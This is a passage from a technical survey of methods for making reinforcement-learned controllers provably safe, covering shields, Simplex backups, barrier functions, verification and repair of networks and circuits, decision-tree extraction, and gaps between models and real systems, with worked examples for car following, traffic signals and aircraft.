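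Fulton and Platzer proved that if the equations describe the motion correctly, the learner never reaches an unsafe state, even during training. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm. It extends to the finished policy if the developer supplies a fallback known to be safe.

They tested the method in a simulation with ordinary Q-learning and a table of values. After 100,000 training steps they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states in which a collision was still avoidable:

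| Outcome | Learner restricted to proved actions | Unrestricted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 (82%) |
| Falls too far behind | 12,375 (96%) | 2,284 (18%) |
| Keeps a steady distance | 473 (3.7%) | 72 (0.6%) |

The absence of crashes confirms the theorem. The restricted learner also found a good policy from more than six times as many starting states as the unrestricted learner, which supports the claim that proved constraints speed up learning. However, it lost the car in front from 96% of starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unrestricted learner, but their table shows that it fell behind more often, mainly because the unrestricted learner had usually crashed instead. Neither policy was close to ready for use, and how well the car drives still depends entirely on the learning. When Fulton and Platzer added random position errors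 in 5% of steps, the restricted policies crashed from between three and seven starting states.

### A backup controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture leaves the network unrestricted until the situation becomes critical. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verifiable backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It resembles the shutdown systems in process plants, except that the backup controller can keep the system running instead of stopping it.

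The monitor must hand over control while the backup can still keep the system safe. For the following car, the backup is full braking, and the formula above gives the handover point.

In a process plant such as the compressed-air supply that Bezold and colleagues modelled, the factory's installed controller could serve as the backup that keeps the pressure from falling too low. If the machines need at least 6 bar, the pressure falls by 0.02 bar per second at the highest demand with no compressor running, a compressor takes 10 seconds to deliver air after a start command, and the monitor checks the pressure every second, then the monitor must hand control to the backup at 6 + 0.02 × (10 + 1) = 6.22 bar. Above that pressure, the learned controller can be left to minimise energy use. If the compressors took 30 seconds to start, the threshold would rise to 6.62 bar and some of the energy saving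 would be lost. The calculation also assumes that all the compressors together can meet the highest demand. Otherwise, the pressure would keep falling after the handover and no threshold would be safe.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture on two physical systems, the first of which was a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They combined the pendulum's two angles and two rotation speeds into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of a region from which the backup can recover. The backup takes over from the network when the index reaches 1 and returns control once the index is below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards a fall, the backup steadied it,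 and the network then resumed control.

The monitoring took very little time. Computing the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, and deciding which controller should act took at most 3.1 microseconds. A full exchange with the network took up to 3,976 microseconds, just within the 4,000 available for each control step.

However, the monitor tested only the present state. A bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the region to a point beyond recovery before the next test. The interval terms in the car formula guard against this problem. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, but say they left this out because of tight computing limits and because the problem never arose in their experiments. They also checked the edge of the region by simulating sample points, which they recognise is not a proof.

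In the second system, a network trained by reinforcement learning drove a wheeled rover along a corridor. Three zones around the rover imposed speed limits of 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s and a complete stop that a person had to acknowledge. The network could command at most 1 m/s, so the speed limits had no effect in a normal run. When the experimenters doubled the network's output to imitate a cyberattack, the zones slowed the rover several times, and it still reached its goal without a stop. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the backup ordered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between two laser scans.

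Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They describe individual runs but do not report an intervention rate, so their results show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but not how much a more cautious monitor would reduce performance.

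In the traditional design, the backup keeps control for good once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when it is safe and uses the incident to retrain the network. The paper's examples are a rover and an artificial pancreas.

A verified backup may not exist. For such cases, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof of the backup with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains the general approach, in which the system computes the backup's path in advance at each step so that it can always return to the last path it found to be safe. The backup can then be a neural network. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft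 from colliding even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This approach requires more computation at every step. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise proposes computing reachable sets in real time to decide when to switch.

### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either replaces the network's command entirely or leaves it unchanged, while a filter based on a barrier function changes the command gradually as the system approaches the edge of the safe set.

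A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the following car, h = gap − v²/(2B) is a natural choice. The filter permits an action only if h falls no faster than a fixed multiple of its present value:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross. If a denotes the rate at which the closing speed grows, the condition for the car becomes

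a ≤ B · (α · h/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, B = 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² if the gap is 24 metres. At 20 metres it may not accelerate, at 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. If the network proposes a forbidden acceleration, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one.

The value of α sets how cautious the filter is. With α = 10 per second, the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² down to a gap of 11.4 metres, almost the same limit as in the formula. But the barrier condition has to hold at every instant, whereas a computer applies it only once per interval. At 11.40 metres the filter would permit the acceleration, and a tenth of a second later the gap would be 1.4 centimetres shorter than the braking distance. A developer who uses a barrier function therefore has to show how the proof accounts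 for the time between updates.

Finding a suitable barrier function is usually the hardest part. It has to account for the limits of the brakes or motors, or the system may reach a state where no available action satisfies the filter's condition. Nath and colleagues note that barrier functions are difficult to find for nonlinear robot dynamics, and that planners using them often assume much simpler motion. A neural network can learn a barrier function, but unless someone verifies the learned function, it only encourages safety and does not guarantee it.

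### Proving that the network stays in the proved region

All the methods described so far check the system while it runs, but Teuber and colleagues check the trained network beforehand. They take the invariant and the permitted actions from a proof in differential dynamic logic, then check whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

If the network chooses only permitted actions in states that satisfy the invariant, safety follows by induction. The car starts in such a state, and the existing proof shows that each permitted action leads to another. The network check does not have to follow the motion over time, so it avoids the overestimates that build up in reachable-set calculations. If engineers retrain the network, they can reuse the proof about the motion and repeat only the network check.

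The condition contains v², but fast network verification tools accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, encloses the curve between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear questions to an existing verifier. Each apparent violation comes with a region in which no unit of the network switches on or off. Within that region the network computes a linear formula, so N³V can compare it with the exact curve and discard false alarms.

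Teuber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two networks, with 128 and 256 units, for car following. Their tool took between 47 seconds and five minutes per analysis, depending on the network and the accuracy of the straight-line approximation. The larger network produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where the tool had found violations. After two rounds, the tool confirmed safety for an unlimited time except at gaps below 0.08. For comparison, the best of four tools that compute reachable sets needed 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states.

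"For an unlimited time" applies only to the model, in which the car in front never changes speed. Teuber and colleagues also set both the braking and the acceleration limit to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond what any road car can do. The result demonstrates the method, but a manufacturer would have to repeat both the training and the proof with realistic values.

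A second study examined networks of 270 units that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, with one network for each previous advisory. Of the eight networks analysed for an intruder in level flight, two were safe and six were unsafe. Each analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. One unsafe network first had the aircraft climb and then told the pilot to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

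A third case, a simulated airship that avoids obstacles in gusty wind, shows that testing can miss unsafe behavior. The trained network flew the airship for 30,000 steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the network's input range. These actions become dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced.

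### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, further training may correct one fault and introduce another. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead change only the decisions that prevent the proof. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the computed reachable set includes a forbidden state, the repair program works backwards to find an earlier cell where a different action would have avoided it, changes the action there and runs the verification again.

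On a car-following problem of the same kind, the program repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for an unlimited time. This took about 2 seconds when the program was given the losing set in advance and 19 seconds when it was given only the rule that collisions are forbidden. The repairs changed 8% and 13% of the policy respectively, mostly near the edge of the losing set. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, perhaps because the original controllers were losing reward through crashes. Retraining without knowledge of the losing set lowered the reward sharply in some runs, and every resulting controller still crashed in tests.

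In another task, a simulated car failed verification even though it had made no unsafe move in 1,000 test runs. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the verification had overestimated the reachable set, so some of the changes may have been unnecessary. The changes affected situations that the test runs almost never reached.

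### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Needed before service | Work at each decision | If the network chooses badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among proved actions | A proved model of the motion | Evaluating two formulas | It must take another proved action |
| Simplex | A backup, and a region from which it can recover | One test of the state, or a computed path for an unverified backup | The backup takes over |
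| Barrier function | A function that suits the motion and the limits of the brakes or motors | Finding the nearest permitted command | The filter adjusts the command |
| Proof about the network | A proved model and a small enough network | None for the proof | The proof fails, and engineers retrain or repair |

The first three approaches, like a shield, work with a network of any size but depend on a component that must keep working in service. Nesti and colleagues ran their monitor and backup on the same computer as the network, but under separate software that the network's software could not alter. They report that this isolation made the design considerably more complicated. A proof about the network removes the need for such a component, but the network then has to behave well even in states that the car would hardly ever reach.

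The amount of performance lost to the restrictions depends mostly on how cautiously engineers draw the safe region. The region that Nesti and colleagues computed for the pendulum was much smaller than the true safe region, so the backup sometimes takes over when the network could still have recovered. Better brakes, shorter decision intervals or more accurate knowledge of the car in front would give the learned controller more freedom under the same proof.

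A developer can also combine proof with runtime monitoring. Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency-braking backup for the small gaps at which they could not prove their retrained network safe. The monitor then has to cover only that narrow range, and the network can control the car without a filter everywhere else.

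## Policies built so that they can be checked

A developer who cannot verify a neural network can deploy a simpler kind of policy instead. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired are of this kind, so a program could change a few of their decisions without affecting the others, whereas changing one weight in an ordinary network affects the output for many states at once. The decisions in a decision tree can also be changed selectively, and people can read a small tree.

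### Extracting a tree from a network

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. While the north–south road has green, a tree for a simplified junction might work as follows:

1. If the green has lasted less than 7 seconds, keep it.
2. Otherwise, if more than six cars are waiting on the east–west road, end the green.
3. Otherwise, if any of those cars has waited more than 60 seconds, end the green.
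4. Otherwise, keep it.

The first line is enough to prove that this tree respects a 7-second minimum green.

Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning can be hard. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried one such method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and after 200,000 runs it scored only 104 out of 200. They therefore train a network first and use it as a teacher. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

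1. Run the current policy (the network at first, then the latest tree) and record the states it visits.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add the pairs to a growing data set.
3. Draw a sample from the data set that favours states where a wrong action would cost most.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

In later rounds, VIPER runs the tree rather than the network because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never enter, and the tree has to learn how to act there too. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best-performing tree.

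The weight of a state s in the third step is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected return if the network stays in charge, and the minimum is over all actions a. Suppose the junction network values its best and worst actions at 5.14 and 5.12 in one state, and at 6 and −20 in another. The weights are 0.02 and 26, so the sample favours the second state by a factor of 1,300. The tree can then be vague where the choice hardly matters and spend its questions where it does.

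The weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with unweighted imitation on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The trees used a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. The size of a tree is its number of nodes, which counts both questions and final actions:

| Score reached | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted imitation |
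|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, with the weights, the return lost through imitation grows in proportion to the length of a run. The earlier guarantee allowed it to grow with the square of the length. However, the proof assumes a type of learning algorithm that does not include tree-fitting, so for VIPER the weighting is a well-motivated rule of thumb.

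VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A developer can prune a tree afterwards. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify a policy one edit at a time, run it again after each edit, and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the policy is not meaningfully worse. The test measures performance, not safety, so the developer has to repeat any proof on the pruned tree.

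### Why a tree is easier to verify

Each question in a decision tree compares one input with a threshold, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box. A tree with 769 nodes divides the states into 385 boxes, each with one action, whereas a network with 128 ReLU units can have up to 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns.

A program can find how much sensor error a decision tolerates just by measuring the distance to the nearest box with a different action. In the junction example, if the green has lasted 20 seconds and four cars are waiting, the longest for 20 seconds, a miscount of up to two cars cannot change the decision. For the 769-node Pong tree, this calculation took less than 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes per state on a comparable network for four states, and ran out of time after an hour on a fifth state. Network verifiers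 have become much faster since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

Trees also simplify proofs about the closed loop. The action is fixed within each box, so if the motion is linear between events, the loop reduces to a finite list of linear cases that a logic solver can check. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The solver has to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen will be on its way back up within 40 steps. The same argument applies to each later fall, so the proof covers a game of any length.

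The 31-node tree for this game had played perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver found that the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle slightly, without changing the tree, also worked. In both cases the solver then proved, in under 5 seconds, that the player never loses.

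### The proof covers the tree, not the network

Bastani and colleagues extracted this tree from a network that did not have that fault; the imitation introduced it. They add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults, because they verified only the tree.

A developer who verifies a tree therefore has to deploy the tree, even if the network performs better. Close agreement between the two is not enough to extend the proof to the network. Suppose a junction controller makes a decision every 5 seconds and the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time. The two still differ 36 times an hour, and each difference can lead to traffic conditions that the proof does not cover.

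A tree also inherits its teacher's shortcomings. In the pole-balancing task, both the network and the tree achieved a perfect score, which required only keeping the pole from falling. Neither was stable in the stricter sense of always settling at the upright position. To get a provably stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to use a conventional control algorithm as the teacher instead of the network.

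### Readable policies at traffic signals

Small policies also suit the computers at real junctions. *SymLight* (2025) searches for signal policies written as short formulas. It notes that existing signal hardware has little memory and computing power, so engineers commonly have to compress a network to fit. A developer would then have to verify the compressed version, whereas a short formula may need no compression. In *π-Light*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues also design readable policies for signals with limited computing resources.

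*Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019) restricts learning to a "regulatable" control function designed for signals, and reports up to 30% less delay than common actuated control. One version matched actuated control after a single training episode. The 30% figure is little help in judging how much delay the restriction adds, because the comparison is with conventional signals, not with an unrestricted network.

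*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) addresses that comparison more directly by extracting readable programs from trained signal networks. The programs performed competitively, needed much less storage and computation, and continued to work well under changed traffic flows and at other junctions. But they only moderately matched the decisions of the original networks, which matters mainly if a program is meant to explain or certify the network rather than replace it. An assessor should ask for the program's size and its delay relative to the network at the junction in question.

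When neighbouring junctions each have their own learner, extracting trees from them requires a different method, because each tree's results depend on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several learners.

### Verifying a simple policy while a network learns

VIPER produces a policy to verify after training, so it does not make the training itself safe. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, a method that repeatedly verifies a simple policy while a network learns. REVEL uses the simple policy as a shield and improves it as training proceeds.

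The shield comes with an invariant, here a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the shield is in control. At each step the combined policy follows one rule:

if every state that the network's action could lead to is in the invariant, take that action; otherwise take the shield's action.

The next state is in the invariant in both cases, so the combined policy is safe whatever the network's weights are. Each round of training then has three steps:

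1. Start the network as a copy of the current shield.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield in force.
3. Fit a new shield to the improved policy and prove that it is safe.

The shield is a set of linear rules, each valid in its own region. To refine it, the program splits a region in two and fits a separate rule to each part, using only coefficients that it can prove are safe. A shield for the following car might start as one cautious braking rule and later have different rules for short and long gaps. The program never has to verify the network, because doing so in every round would take too long.

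Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems. It kept training safe in many cases where a method that only limits the average safety cost did not, and it found better policies than a method with a fixed shield. Their error bound grows with the probability that the shield intervenes. When the shield acts, the outcome does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful.

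The method needs a formula for the worst possible motion and a first shield built by hand and proved safe. The finished policy still contains the network, so the monitor and the shield must keep working in service. A developer could avoid this by using the last shield alone, probably with some loss of performance.

### Joining separately trained parts

For a long task, a developer can leave each learned policy unverified and apply the formal model only to how the policies fit together. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, do this for a robot-like agent that must have at least a 95% chance of crossing a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava.

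A separate policy handles each part of the route. Each policy has entry conditions (where it may start), exit conditions (where it must finish), a time limit and a required probability of success. Any state that meets one policy's exit conditions must also meet the entry conditions of the next. The high-level model is a small Markov decision process in which each action runs one policy and leads either to that policy's exit or to failure.

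For a three-room route to have a 95% chance of success, each policy must succeed about 98.3% of the time, since 0.983³ is about 0.95. If one policy reaches only 97% after training, the program can raise the requirement for the other two to 99% or choose another route. In the experiments, the program avoided rooms where training failed and trained only the policies the route needed. A factory could likewise divide an assembly task into fetching, carrying and inserting a part, and retrain one policy without retesting the others.

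The guarantee for the whole route holds only if each policy meets its requirement from every permitted entry state. Neary and colleagues estimate the success rates by running the policies, so this part of the evidence comes from testing. By the rule of three, showing a success rate of at least 98.3% for a single room with 95% confidence takes about 180 runs without a failure. Even then, a policy with a high average over many entry states can fail often from one of them. The method organises the testing of a long task, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to show that failures are extremely rare.

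### Controllers that compile to circuits

Kresse and colleagues use a type of policy that is easy to check but hard to read. Their controllers are Boolean circuits, which process only zeros and ones:

1. The circuit compares each input with a row of thresholds and records which ones it exceeds.
2. Two layers of lookup tables process the results. Each table reads six bits and outputs one, so it needs only 64 stored bits.
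3. The circuit counts the ones in the last layer and converts the count into an action.

The training program sets the tables by gradient descent, as it would set the weights of a network. The finished circuit does no rounded arithmetic, the results of which could differ between machines. It takes the same action in any two states that lie between the same thresholds, because it cannot distinguish them. In the car-following task, 81 thresholds for the gap and 81 for the relative speed divide the states into 6,724 cells, each covering about 2.5 metres of gap and 5 metres per second of relative speed.

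These cells make reachable sets easier to calculate. A tool still has to overestimate the motion, but the controller's action in each cell is known exactly.

### Turning a failed proof into a patch

When the reachable set includes an unsafe state, Kresse and colleagues' program, ReachECO, looks for an earlier decision to change. In the parts buffer with a one-step conveyor, for example, a policy that releases a part into a full buffer has no safe action one step later. ReachECO would change that "release" to "hold" and check that the new choice leaves a safe action for the following step.

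Repairs can conflict because a controller has only one action per cell. One failure might require a car to steer left in a cell where another requires it to steer right. ReachECO keeps all the safe alternatives it finds for each failure, and a solver looks for a combination that repairs every failure without conflict and stays close to the original policy. If there is none, the program searches further back in time.

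The final repair is a small added circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the count. In every other cell the correction is zero, so the controller's output does not change. For car following, when the program had the losing set, the patch added an average of 129 lookup tables to a controller of about 1,270. The decision time stayed at 90 nanoseconds.

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure:

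- If ReachECO returns a certified controller, no run from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the time checked. If the reachable set stops growing, this holds for an unlimited time.
- ReachECO always finishes, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown".
- If it searches all actions and some controller with the same cells would pass its check, it finds a certified one.

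The third theorem is less useful in practice than it seems, since Kresse and colleagues call an exhaustive search "largely aspirational". All three theorems assume that the computed bounds on the motion cover every possible run. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they first derived some of these bounds with the help of generative AI, and say that at least one author checked such material independently. An assessor should have someone check the bounds again, because an error in them would invalidate the certificate.

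### What the repairs achieved

In car following, average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 almost entirely because the repaired controllers did not crash. Before the repair, the controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs, averaging 25%, and each crash subtracted 2,000 points. If three-quarters of the runs score about 3,900 and the rest score little before losing 2,000, the average is about 2,400. The model, which Teuber and colleagues also used, has unrealistically strong brakes.

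Retraining could also produce certified controllers if the program had the losing set, but it changed the action in 97% of states for the circuits and 48% for ordinary networks, compared with 8% for ReachECO. Each changed action can affect the controller's performance, so a developer would have to repeat much more of the performance testing after retraining.

The spacecraft-docking results are more impressive, because no tool in the ARCH-COMP competition had proved the competition's own network safe for the full starting set. Kresse and colleagues trained three circuits for the task and proved all of them safe from a larger starting set until the spacecraft had docked. This took more than 850 decisions, while the competition requires only 40. One circuit needed no repair and another needed changes to five cells. The third, which had broken the speed limit in about a quarter of test runs from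 the starting set, needed changes to 3,309 of about 689 million cells. Repair and proof took between 15 and 65 minutes per circuit. These proofs do not apply to the competition's network, but they show how much the choice of policy can affect what can be proved.

The circuit with five changed cells had passed all its tests, and so had the simulated car, whose 39 changed cells were about 0.1% of its total. In such cases nobody knows whether the original controller had a rare fault or the tool overestimated the reachable set. The changes are still worthwhile if they reduce performance only slightly, because the developer gains a proof. But an assessor should not count the changed cells as faults that testing missed.

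The three tasks have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge. The junction controller would need 10¹⁶ cells even on a coarse grid. The reachable set might include only a small fraction of those cells, but traffic at a junction can develop in many ways, which could make the set much larger.

Searches that look many steps back also take a lot of computation. In the car-following task with gaps up to 100 metres, ReachECO sometimes had to plan 11 or more steps ahead. With 11 candidate actions per step, an 11-step search covers up to 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, sequences. Without the losing set, the search was feasible only when the program considered no action except full braking. On a smaller version, with gaps up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds with no information about the losing set, 29 seconds when the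 program learned parts of it along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set. A developer who can derive the losing set from the equations of motion should therefore supply it.

### Whether simple policies perform worse

Bastani and colleagues' trees matched their networks on Pong, a toy version of Pong and pole balancing. The researchers draw on earlier work suggesting that networks do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better rules. If so, a good simple policy often exists, and a network can help to find it. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describe extraction from a network as unsatisfactory and instead present a tree that gradient descent can train directly. Both describe the resulting policies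 as high-performing.

In other results, the tree performs worse than the network it was extracted from. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014, 4% below the network's 4,189, even with 9,757 nodes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly whenever a tree is a bad approximation of the network's policy.

How much performance a tree loses depends strongly on its size limit. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits trees to 16 final actions, or 31 nodes, to keep them readable, and compares them with networks to measure the lost performance. In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, a tree of that size played the toy game perfectly in tests but only matched its opponent in full Pong. A 127-node tree lost only one point out of 21 in full Pong.

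The evidence from the circuits is mixed. In docking, they earned 1% to 3% less reward than the competition's network. In car following, the unrepaired circuits scored 2,434 on average, compared with 3,254 for a network from Teuber and colleagues' study, and most crashed more often than that network. After repair, the circuits scored higher than the network, but the network had not been repaired and crashed in 13% of runs.

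Part of the disagreement comes from treating "readable" and "checkable" as the same thing. A proof program can process a tree with thousands of nodes or a circuit with thousands of lookup tables, so a developer who needs only a proof can often keep most of the performance. A road authority that wants to audit and adjust its signal plans, as Chen and colleagues describe, needs a policy that its engineers can follow line by line, and a policy small enough for that may perform much worse. The developer can extract trees of several sizes and report the traffic delay for each, so that the authority can decide how much extra delay to accept for a readable policy.

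## When the model does not match the real system

A proof about a car that follows another applies to the car in the model. Suppose an assessor certifies a controller on the assumption that the car can always brake at 5 m/s², and the car is closing on the one in front at 10 m/s. The formula derived earlier lets it accelerate until the gap is 11.4 metres. If it begins to brake there, it needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed, so 1.4 metres remain. On a wet road the brakes might deliver only 3 m/s². The car then needs 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 metres and has 11.4, so it hits the car in front at

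√(10² − 2 × 3 × 11.4) = 5.6 m/s

or about 20 km/h. Every step of the proof is still correct. One of its assumptions is false, and a proof checker cannot discover this because it works only with the model.

### When the tokens and the lamps disagree

The proof for the junction concerns tokens in a Petri net, so it protects drivers only if the tokens match the lamps. Suppose pair 1 is due to turn red. The net moves the token from Green to Red and returns the Safe token, but the relay that switches the lamp is stuck, so the green light stays on. The net now permits pair 2 to turn green. If it does, two conflicting directions have a green light, even though the sum of the Safe and Green tokens is still 1, as the proof requires.

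The junction's conflict monitor would catch this. An engineer can also change the net so that the Safe token returns only when a current sensor confirms that the green lamp is off. If the relay sticks, the token stays where it is and no other pair can turn green. Pair 1 then stays green indefinitely, so the controller also needs a time limit after which it switches to flashing red. The original problem can still return, but only if the relay sticks and the sensor also reports "off" for a lamp that is on.

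If a detector misses a motorcycle in pair 3, the controller registers an empty queue, and the 120-second deadline for serving a queue never starts. The proof that every queue gets a green in time still holds in the model, because the model has no queue there. The controller can avoid this problem by serving each pair regularly, whether or not it detects anyone, but each unnecessary turn wastes 12 seconds (a 7-second green and a 5-second clearance). The proof about conflicting greens is unaffected because it does not use the detectors. An assessor should therefore check which sensors and switches each property depends on.

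### Wrong parameters

When a parameter is uncertain, developers usually prove the requirement for its worst value. For the following car, this means a larger gap. The last column of the table gives the gap the car would need before accelerating, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, if the developer had assumed each level of braking.

| Actual braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Collision speed if braking starts at 11.4 m (m/s) | Gap required by a proof for this braking (m) |
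|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | no collision | 11.4 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 8.8 | 53.0 |

The 1.4-metre margin covers only a small error, since braking at less than about 4.4 m/s² leads to a collision. A controller proved safe for braking at 1 m/s² would be safe on much worse roads, but it would leave a 53-metre gap even in dry weather, and other drivers would keep moving into it.

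Combining the worst value of every parameter can also be needlessly cautious. In the earlier example, two cars travelling at 30 m/s needed a gap of 38 metres because the front car could brake at 8 m/s² and the following car at only 5 m/s². If the following car's braking falls to 3 m/s² while the front car's stays at 8 m/s², the gap rises to 99 metres. But rain affects both cars, and if both lose two-fifths of their braking, 61 metres are enough. A developer can use the smaller figure only if the model includes this link between the two cars' braking and someone has checked that it holds, for instance when the front car has new tyres and the following car has worn ones.

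### Sensor error

Sensor errors require similar caution. If the following car's sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres and 0.3 m/s, the controller must treat the gap as 0.5 metres shorter than measured and the closing speed as 0.3 m/s higher. At a measured closing speed of 10 m/s, it therefore needs a measured gap of 12.6 metres instead of 11.4.

The calculation is harder when a neural network estimates the state from camera images and its errors affect many decisions in a row. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) model the sensor, estimator and controller as one closed loop whose only outside inputs are physical disturbances and errors within a stated bound. They treat the error as an opponent and calculate, for every state on a grid, how close the worst sequence of errors could bring the system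 to a forbidden state. The states from which the system could reach a forbidden state form the losing set for that controller.

In one case study by Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. The team measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and found that the controller could tolerate 99.68% of them. If every error stays within the bound that covers this share, the aircraft remains on the runway for the 20 seconds analysed, whatever order the errors come in.

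The 99.68% figure is the share of errors on the test images that stayed within the bound, not the share of the time that the aircraft is safe. The proof does not cover the remaining errors, about one in 300. But a single large error would seldom push the aircraft off the runway, because the calculation assumes that the errors keep working against it. The figure also depends on how well the simulated images represent a real runway with rain on the lens.

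The analysis also helps with design. The original controller failed at 99.7% coverage, but Lin and colleagues found other settings that passed. Some settings failed for reasons an engineer can understand. For example, one controller reacted so strongly to its estimated position that it overcorrected and left the runway.

In a second study, a rover drives among obstacles in the dark, and its possible position error grows by 0.1 metres every second until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive without headlights from each state. They also ran 10,000 random tests from every grid point, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found.

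The method uses a grid, so it suits only systems with few state variables. The two vehicles have three each, whereas a quadrotor with 12 would need 10²⁴ cells at 100 steps per variable. An error bound also describes some failures poorly, such as a camera missing a pedestrian altogether, though it suits a distance reading that is half a metre out.

### Events the model leaves out

No bound helps with an event that nobody modelled, such as a car that cuts in and suddenly reduces the gap from 30 metres to 8. A runtime monitor can detect that the gap has changed in a way the equations do not allow. But at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the following car needs 10 metres to brake and has only 8, so the monitor raises the alarm too late to prevent a collision.

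Monitors are also slow to detect small discrepancies, because they have to tolerate sensor noise. On the wet road, braking at 3 m/s² instead of 5 changes the closing speed by only 0.2 m/s every tenth of a second. If the monitor ignores discrepancies of up to 0.6 m/s, it needs 0.4 seconds to detect the problem even with perfect readings. By then the gap has shrunk by 3.8 metres. With a lower threshold, the monitor would react sooner but interrupt normal driving more often.

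In a factory, there may be more time to detect a mismatch. Suppose a worker puts a repaired part into the parts buffer by hand. The buffer now holds three parts, but the net still records two and permits another release. A sensor that counts the parts independently would show the mismatch before the next part arrives.

### Wrong requirements and later changes

A monitor that compares the motion with the model cannot find a mistake in the requirement. If the requirement for the following car covers only the gap in front, a controller can meet that requirement by braking so abruptly that the car is hit from behind. People have to find such omissions by reviewing the requirement with those who know the road or the process, and by comparing it with records of incidents and near misses. These records contain events that reviewers did not imagine, but they arrive late and omit unreported events.

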